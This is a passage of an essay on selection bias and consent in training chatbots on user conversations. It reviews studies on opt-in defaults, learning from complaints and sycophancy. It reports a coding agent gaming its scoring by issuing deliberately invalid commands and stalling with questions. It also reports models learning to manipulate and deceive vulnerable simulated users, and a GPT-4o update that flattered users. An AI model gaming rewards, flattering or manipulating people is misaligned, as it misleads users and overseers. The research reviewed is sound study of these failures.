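In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) studied how the design of an offer affects who accepts it. They asked 5,028 American Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing their posts, likes and other data with researchers and advertisers. Participants were randomly assigned to see "yes", "no" or neither already selected, and prices either below or above $50. They knew that a computer might pick them for a real sale, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

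People asked for 14% to 22% less money under the opt-out default than under opt-in. Those who asked for the least tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and the design of the offer also swayed them most. A company that chose whichever design brought in the most data could therefore over-represent them in its data. The researchers estimated that switching from that design to the least biased one would cut the bias by 46.5% on average, while losing only 7.7% of the data. They also found that a design that brings in nearly everyone can reduce bias because it leaves few people out.

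The Australian mothers who volunteered were older, richer and better educated, while the Facebook users most willing to sell were younger, poorer and less educated. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of money. But they suggest that a company that asked users to donate their chats might attract different people from one that paid for them, and that neither group would be representative of all users.

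Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and offered them $20 for their chat histories, on top of $4 for the survey. Only 237, about one in five, accepted. Single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating, other factors being equal. Long-standing users and people who told chatbots more about themselves were also more likely to donate, while happier people were less likely. A companion chatbot trained on these chats would therefore learn disproportionately from people who were less happy and more open with chatbots.

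The paper's supplement is inconsistent about heavy users. Its table shows that people who used the chatbots more intensively were less likely to donate, but the text beside it describes donors as more intensive users. Donors also had to install a browser extension, which probably put off people who were less comfortable with computers. They then chose which conversations to share, and that selection would remain even if every user agreed to donate. Letting people hold back a chat about a psychotic episode protects their privacy, but it leaves the developer with fewer examples of how a model should respond to one.

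In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found, more reassuringly, that people who agreed to share further data hardly differed from those who didn't. They went back to 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and asked for their records of paid studies on Prolific; 425 agreed and 342 didn't. The median person in each group had about one ChatGPT conversation every four days, and the groups didn't differ significantly in age, gender, ethnicity or country after correction for the number of tests.

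But all 767 had already given researchers their chats. The earlier study had found 2,884 eligible people, and nearly three-quarters of them had dropped out before this comparison began. Sehgal and colleagues don't compare them with those who stayed, so the result can't show whether the first request caused any bias. It does show that a second request needn't add much bias among people who had agreed to the first.

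### People whom the rules leave out

Some groups are underrepresented in the data whatever individual users choose. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub exclude business accounts by default, so their data contains relatively few conversations from hospitals, law firms and large companies. To extend the invented example, suppose business customers make up 30% of all users and 70% of them want the model to voice doubt. The true figure for all users would then be 54.6%, but the opt-out data would still show 45.5%. Leaving out business customers would account for 6.6 points of that 9.1-point gap. The company would then improve its data more by getting permission from some business customers than by choosing between opt-in and opt-out for everyone else.

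Excluding minors, as Microsoft said it did in 2025, has a similar effect. A company that leaves out teenagers will know less about what confuses a 14-year-old doing homework. Most people would probably accept that loss to protect children, and the company could still run small studies with parents' permission.

Differences between countries' laws add to the imbalance. Europeans can apparently opt out of Meta's training data more easily than Americans can, and Google's 2024 developer terms excluded free-quota prompts from most of Europe from product improvement. If nearly all of a company's users who write in a language live in one country, their absence leaves few conversations in that language, even if they are a small share of all users.

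Because rating a chat overrides a user's refusal to have it used for training, the data includes some chats from people who refused, but only those that pleased or annoyed them enough to rate.

The example also counts each user once, while a training set may count each conversation separately. Someone with 1,000 conversations then has a hundred times as much influence as someone with ten. A developer could reduce this imbalance by limiting how many conversations it uses from each person.

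### People who don't use chatbots

No consent rule can add conversations from people who have never talked to an AI model. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey from June 2025 in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. That share has probably fallen, but the people who go longest without using it may be the least like existing users.

Replacing users' chats with paid annotators' work would do little to bring in non-users. When Zhou and colleagues recruited 500 Americans on Prolific in September 2025, under 5% had never used a chat model, far below the share of the public who have never used ChatGPT. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since someone who has never used ChatGPT may have used a rival, but the gap is large enough to support the conclusion.

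Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 136 people who used chat models rarely or never and 94 who used them at least a few times a week. Women were 30% less likely than men to be regular users, and people in rural areas were 40% less likely than those in cities. When asked to pick their most important tasks, people who rarely or never used the models chose physical tasks more than four times as often as regular users, and caregiving 60% more often. In separate interviews, rare users and non-users described trouble with insurance policies, pensions and medical websites. Many weren't opposed to chatbots but found new technology hard to learn. A developer that trains only on existing conversations may keep improving its model's creative writing but have little idea that a retired teacher needs help with a pension form.

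### Correcting for the people who are missing

The simplest correction is weighting, which counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily. In the invented opt-in data, 20% of ordinary users and 4% of privacy-minded ones took part, so the company could give each privacy-minded user five times the weight of an ordinary one, which would restore the true figure of 48%.

But weighting works only if the privacy-minded users who agreed resemble those who refused. Suppose 60% of the privacy-minded users who agreed want the model to voice doubt, compared with 80% of all privacy-minded users. Weighting would give 44%, which is better than no correction but still 4 points too low. A company also can't see which users are privacy-minded. It can see their country, language and how often they log in, but these may have little to do with why some refused. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a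 Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that bias remained in a poll on the 2024 American presidential election even though the pollsters had used matching to make their sample resemble the population.

Weighting can also put users' privacy at risk. If a developer repeated a few privacy-minded users' chats during training to give those users more influence, the model would be more likely to memorise those chats. It would be safer to give the users' judgements more weight in the reward model.

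Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for unmeasured differences with a Heckman selection model, which usually has two steps. The first estimates how likely each person was to donate, in this case from their age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used Character.AI. The second adds a term to the main analysis for each donor, equal to φ(z)/Φ(z), where z is the donor's score from the first step. Here φ(z) is the height of the normal bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The term is largest for people who seemed unlikely to donate but did anyway, presumably for reasons the researchers hadn't measured.

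This correction is most reliable when some factor affects whether people donate but has no other connection with the outcome. Zhang and colleagues had no such factor, because every variable in their first step also appeared in their analysis of well-being. Their correction therefore relied heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. A company could create such a factor by randomly offering some users $5 for their chats and others $20. The size of the offer would affect who agreed, but it wouldn't change what people had already typed.

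*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) suggests combining a large self-selected dataset with a survey of a random sample. A chatbot company could ask several thousand randomly chosen users, including people who had refused to let their conversations be used for training, a few short questions and use their answers to adjust the chat data. People who had refused might still be willing to say whether they like a model to express doubt. Some users would ignore the survey, so it would need a good response rate.

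Outside researchers have more difficulty studying people who refuse, because those people are missing from the data. For this reason, Tazare and colleagues couldn't measure how much opt-outs distort medical research. Websites that refuse AI training can also be missing from the data. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) found that site lists from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs because they leave out sites that block the archive's crawler. A chatbot company knows how many accounts have refused, and could publish the numbers by country, language and type of plan without reading anyone's chats.

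### Paying and asking the right people

Payment can help fill particular gaps. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a collection of 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The researchers chose these countries because they had received little attention in earlier privacy research. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for money.

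This brought in people from countries that other datasets neglect, but they were not a representative sample of those countries. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used donors from the same four countries and the same site, describes its participants as a convenience sample. It had no targets for age, gender, education or whether people lived in towns or the countryside. A farmer in rural Nigeria who shares a phone, for example, is unlikely to do paid tasks on Clickworker.

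A company can improve on this by deciding whom it needs before it asks. It could set a target for, say, women over 60 in rural areas, choose them at random from its accounts, explain the request by phone and let them leave out any conversations they want. This would cost much more per chat than collecting everything by default. But the opt-in data from 16.8 million people in the example was no more accurate than a random sample of 67 people, so a few thousand people chosen this way could be worth the money, at least for finding out what users want.

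Sending one new request with a clear explanation to people who had already refused seems reasonable, but repeated offers with rising payments would put pressure on them. If they still said no, the company could report that their group was underrepresented instead of guessing what its members wanted.

### Users and everyone else affected

Even perfect data on users would leave out many people whom a model affects. For example, a hospital's billing staff might use a chatbot to answer patients' complaints. The staff, who are the users, may prefer short, firm replies that close the case, while the patients may want an explanation and a way to appeal. If the chatbot's developer trained on conversations from a representative sample of billing staff, it would learn the staff's preferences accurately but still know little about what the patients wanted.

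The data should represent different people depending on what the developer is trying to decide. Users are the best judges of whether a coding assistant's explanation is clear. They have less authority over how a model should write about an ex-husband, screen a job applicant or reply to a patient, because other people bear the consequences.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the make-up of the group giving feedback influences a model's values as well as its accuracy. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they write that people's social positions affect what they notice, and that marginalised groups can sometimes see problems that others miss. They argue that each person's feedback doesn't have to be balanced, because several distinct perspectives can produce a balanced model. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't provide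 experimental evidence that more diverse feedback produces a better model.

If they are right, a company shouldn't always aim for a group that mirrors the population. If a rare disease affects one person in 2,000, a proportional sample of 1,000 people would probably include nobody who has it. A company that wanted its model to handle that disease well would have to recruit far more patients than a proportional sample would include. Averages can also hide disagreement. If 48% of users want a model to voice doubt and 52% don't, training it to satisfy the majority would displease almost half, and it might be better to let each user choose.

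Asking for consent to training doesn't work for people who don't use the product, because they have no conversations to share or withhold. The company could instead pay some of the hospital's patients to read sample replies and say which ones they find fair.

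## How well users' conversations teach a model

A company can train a model on conversations from exactly the right people and still improve it little. The public-good argument for using chats by default depends mostly on whether they teach the model well, and if they do, users also have a stronger claim to payment.

### Turning a complaint into a lesson

Few people press a chatbot's rating buttons. But users often correct the chatbot, repeat themselves and ask for changes, so researchers have looked for ways to train on those messages instead.

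*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a chatbot can often fix a mistake once someone points it out. Suppose a chatbot drafts a letter about a hospital bill and the user replies that it named the wrong insurer. The developer then takes four steps.

1. It records the conversation so far, the draft and the user's reply.
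2. It shows the same model the conversation again, with the user's reply added as a hint.
3. It calculates how likely the model now is to write each word of the original draft. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. It adjusts the model, without the hint, so that words the hint made less likely become rarer and words it made more likely become more common.

The training signal for each word is:

A = ln [ p(word, given the conversation and the reply) / p(word, given the conversation) ]

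To use invented numbers, suppose the model gave the wrong insurer's name a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the draft, and gives it 0.03 after seeing the complaint. The signal is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training pushes strongly against that name. If "Dear" had a probability of 0.9 both times, its signal is zero and training doesn't push it either way. The developer needs no rating, annotator or reward model. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move, so the model learns almost nothing from the message.

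Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on four small open models with 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected because users reacted to the answers. They also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows its scores.

| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
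|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on users' conversations produced small gains, which varied between models. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on general requests and lost 1.2 on maths and coding.

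Models trained on the selected conversations did better on every test than those trained on random ones, though the selected conversations made up only about 3% of WildChat. A company might therefore get most of the benefit from a small share of its chats, which weakens the case for keeping everyone's for years. It would still have to search a large collection to find those chats, but it could limit the search to users who had consented.

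The results also suggest that the users' messages were the useful part of these conversations. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot's answers in the same dataset, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Older OpenAI models had written those answers, and Qwen3-4B was already better than some of those models.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. In a test with simulated users who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. Users might accept this more readily than general training, because the person whose chats the company uses gets the benefit.

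### Learning from answers people disliked

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints to train a model. An AI system had labelled 88,920 WildChat conversations, and users seemed dissatisfied in 12% of them and satisfied in 5%. A developer who learns from complaints therefore has more than twice as much material as one who learns from signs of satisfaction.

The method shows the current model an answer that a user disliked, along with the user's complaint, and tells it to write a better one. It treats the new answer as better than the old one. Training then minimises −ln σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and s measures how much more likely the new answer has become, relative to the old one, since training began. Next, the model writes new answers to the same requests and is trained again. Nobody checks that each new answer is better, so the method relies on this being true often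 enough.

After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test of difficult questions from real users. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model rated its answers above a reference model's 46.6% of the time, up from 37.7%. But such judges tend to give higher ratings to long answers, and adjusting for length reduced the gain from 9 points to 3.

Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, treating answers that users liked as the better ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score fell to 37.9 after two rounds. The liked answers were a fixed set from older chatbots, and the model may have copied those chatbots' weaknesses, so the result doesn't show that praise is useless.

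*DRIFT* also comes close to testing whether a developer needs real users. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a dataset in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had scored the answers. The table compares the best scores from each kind of data.

| Model and test | Real users' complaints | GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, WildBench | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| 14 billion parameters, WildBench | 58.4 | 59.3 |
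| 7 billion parameters, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 46.6 | 41.0 |
| 14 billion parameters, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 48.8 | 48.9 |

Real complaints had a clear advantage in only one of the four comparisons, even though WildBench's questions come from the same collection as the complaints. The experiment wasn't designed for this comparison. The two datasets contain different requests, and both versions were apparently first trained briefly on 491 real conversations. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim that a company needs its users' chats.

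### When the complaint misleads

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined whether a model learns more if the developer uses what a user's complaint says, as well as the fact that the user complained. The results were more mixed.

Researchers took requests from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, in which users had complained about the answers. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the answers, either from the request alone or from the request and the complaint. The researchers then trained two older open models on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

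Using the content of users' complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people. It lowered all four scores on WildBench, which has longer questions. In the worst case, a model trained on rewrites that used the complaints scored 31.8, compared with 51.7 for one trained on rewrites that ignored them.

One suggested explanation is that users often complain that a response doesn't meet a requirement they never stated. A user requests a letter, for example, and then says it should be shorter. If the developer trains the model to write short letters in response to the original request, the model learns to guess at unstated wishes. Guessing might help with vague requests, but it hurts when the request is already precise, as requests in WildBench usually are.

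The complaints didn't clearly identify requests worth training on, either. On WildBench, models trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well as models trained on its answers to requests that had drawn complaints, though most of the differences were tiny. Detecting complaints is also difficult. When Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to classify users' messages as praise, complaints or neither, it got about 55% right on conversations that people had labelled in full.

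These results don't refute those of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who adjusted individual words in the original answer instead of training on a complete rewrite. The models also differed, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

A later method tries to solve the problem by sorting feedback first. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into separate points and classifies them by how they relate to the original request. If every good answer must meet a point, as with the insurer's name, the model learns it as a general rule. If good answers could differ on it, as with a request for an angrier tone, a separate component learns when to suggest it. The model learns nothing from unrelated points, such as a request for a recipe. Li and colleagues report strong results on two tests of learning from feedback, but the model being trained does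 the sorting, so it may misjudge the same requests it failed to understand.

### People who say thank you for a failure

Users often thank a chatbot that hasn't helped them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions. In 127 runs lasting up to a year, very small models worked through tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

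In the first experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store and was scored out of 100. When the judge could check whether each purchase was right, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first and then lost most of the gain.

Kongsilp then built a separate program to judge attempts from the user's reaction. One version counted polite thanks as success. It gave the highest score to an attempt in which the model had bought nothing, because the simulated shopper thanked the model warmly for trying. Three of the five runs with that version collapsed after learning from such failures on the first night.

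An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 of models that learned from true outcomes. But by day 60, the scores of those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Clear approval was rare, so they were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few caused the decline.

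The last experiment used customer service, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking correctly. The program identified their thanks accurately, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Something else caused part of that fall, because the success rate also fell, to 13%, when models learned only from true successes.

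All the users in this study were simulated, and in the shopping task the models mostly just learned to complete a purchase. Larger models may be more robust, but any model that learns from users' reactions would still be limited by what those users can see. The patient knows whether a letter names the right insurer, but probably not whether it gives the right appeal deadline. A grateful reply to a letter with the wrong deadline would teach the model to repeat the error.

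### What coding assistants have learned

Coding assistants should be well suited to learning from users, because programmers can check some results by running the code. When GitHub announced its new default in 2026, it said that training on Microsoft employees' interactions had brought "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", meaning that programmers accepted more of the suggestions they saw.

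GitHub gave no figures and didn't say what it had compared. Even if the gain was large, it came from the data of employees at one software company, who may write different code from students or hobbyists. The result can't show how much the public's data would add, or whether volunteers could have supplied it. GitHub could argue that it wants the public's data because that code may be different.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, trained a model on users' responses and reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about the same number of suggestions as before. They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but they didn't get noticeably more code they wanted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*,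 the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and later reconsidered. Accepting a suggestion also doesn't show that the code is secure.

Cursor has better evidence about ordinary customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the company's coding agent on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The new version also responded about 10% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

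The agent also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to give one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the scoring.

Earlier, GitHub had used volunteers' data to build a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit. GitHub first trained a model on proposed code changes from inside the company, but it did worse than an ordinary model because finished changes don't show the steps that led to them. The company then recorded editing sessions by internal volunteers. A smaller set of high-quality edits produced better models than a larger, less carefully chosen one. This is good evidence that volunteers can supply enough data for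 a specialised tool, but weaker evidence for a general chatbot, which has to handle far more kinds of request.

### Users reward what pleases them

Even users who can see the result may prefer an answer that is bad for them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested training on user feedback with Meta's chatbot, where users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it alongside helpfulness and safety reward models trained on expert annotations.

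Researchers compared a chatbot trained without the heart score to two versions trained with it, one giving the score a small weight and the other a larger weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The paper's results show that helpfulness and safety scores both fell, and that helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased, although its introduction says both held up.

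The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly". When training gave too much weight to hearts, the chatbot learned to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since few people send a heart after a refusal. In Liu and colleagues' datasets, users similarly tended to praise a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused.

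On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

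Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided to release the update. A small group of users had tried the model and seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI, which had no test specifically for flattery, sided with the users and later described this as "the wrong call".

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a rating overrides an opt-out, so people who have refused training still supply ratings but not typed corrections. This exception lets the companies collect more of the feedback that OpenAI thinks contributed to the problem.

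Training on user feedback could teach a model worse habits than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on simulated users' feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive people for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could easily miss this behavior.

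Real people may be easier or harder to manipulate than simulated ones, but the experiment shows why more feedback isn't necessarily safer. If wary users are more likely to refuse training, the remaining ratings would come disproportionately from people who are swayed by flattery. This is a guess that none of these experiments tests.

### Writing for a company that is listening

A clear request for consent could change what people type as well as who agrees. Someone who has just read that the company may train on a chat might leave out a medical diagnosis, making both their request and any correction they give less useful for training. Or they might explain more carefully what was wrong with a response. *ThoughtTrace* acknowledges that being observed could affect its participants.

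Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all used WildChat, whose users had twice agreed to the collection and publication of their chats. So conversations from people who have agreed can improve a model. But none of the training experiments described here compares people who were reminded about training with people who weren't, so these experiments can't show whether the same people would have taught the model more if they had forgotten they were being recorded.

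People's reasons for using a chatbot affect what they write. LMSYS's users came mainly to test and compare models, and their conversations are shorter and contain more odd or poorly defined tasks. The requests that earned praise there were of lower quality than average, and many came from people trying to get a model to break its rules. In WildChat, where people were mostly doing everyday tasks, the praised requests were of higher quality than average. Both groups had reason to know that others would see their chats, so the difference probably has more to do with why they were using the chatbot than with that knowledge. A company that recruited people to "help train our model" might get conversations more like those in LMSYS.

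In response to the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI planned to let users opt in to some early testing. These users know the company wants their criticism, so they may look harder for faults. They may also like the product more than most users do.

### Effort, filler and the paid expert

Paying people for conversations can produce chats with little content. When researchers offered people $1 to chat about politics, most typed nothing. That offer paid people for starting a conversation, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if people were paid for careful corrections. The InVivoGPT researchers avoided the problem by buying existing chats, but a company that bought chats every year would lose this advantage once its users expected to be paid.

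Companies can pay annotators to make careful judgements, but even annotators disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that annotators selected by OpenAI for one of its earlier models agreed with each other 76% of the time, while Anthropic's agreed 63% of the time. If they were choosing between two answers, guessing would produce 50% agreement. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but people can also reasonably prefer different answers.

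Annotators seem better than users at noticing problems in what users like. In Meta's experiment, a safety score based on annotators' judgements fell as the number of hearts rose. OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about a model that users liked, and the company's Project Lily contractors now look for flattery in ChatGPT's replies. But annotators often don't know facts that the user knows. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues had annotators and users judge the same answers, so their studies can't show which group's judgements would train the better model.

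A company could test how reminders and pay affect what a model learns from conversations, using people who had already agreed to training. It would remind half of them before each chat that it might use the conversation. Within each half, it would randomly offer some people a flat monthly fee, others a fee for each correction, and the rest nothing. It would train a copy of the same model on an equal number of conversations from each group, and have experts check the answers for accuracy without knowing which model wrote them. Because everyone had agreed before the test began, any difference would come from how people wrote rather than from who had refused.

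If people who got reminders taught the model as well as people who didn't, the company could no longer argue that being open with users makes the data worse. Paying for each correction would be worthwhile only if the corrections were accurate, so the experts would also need to check a sample of them.
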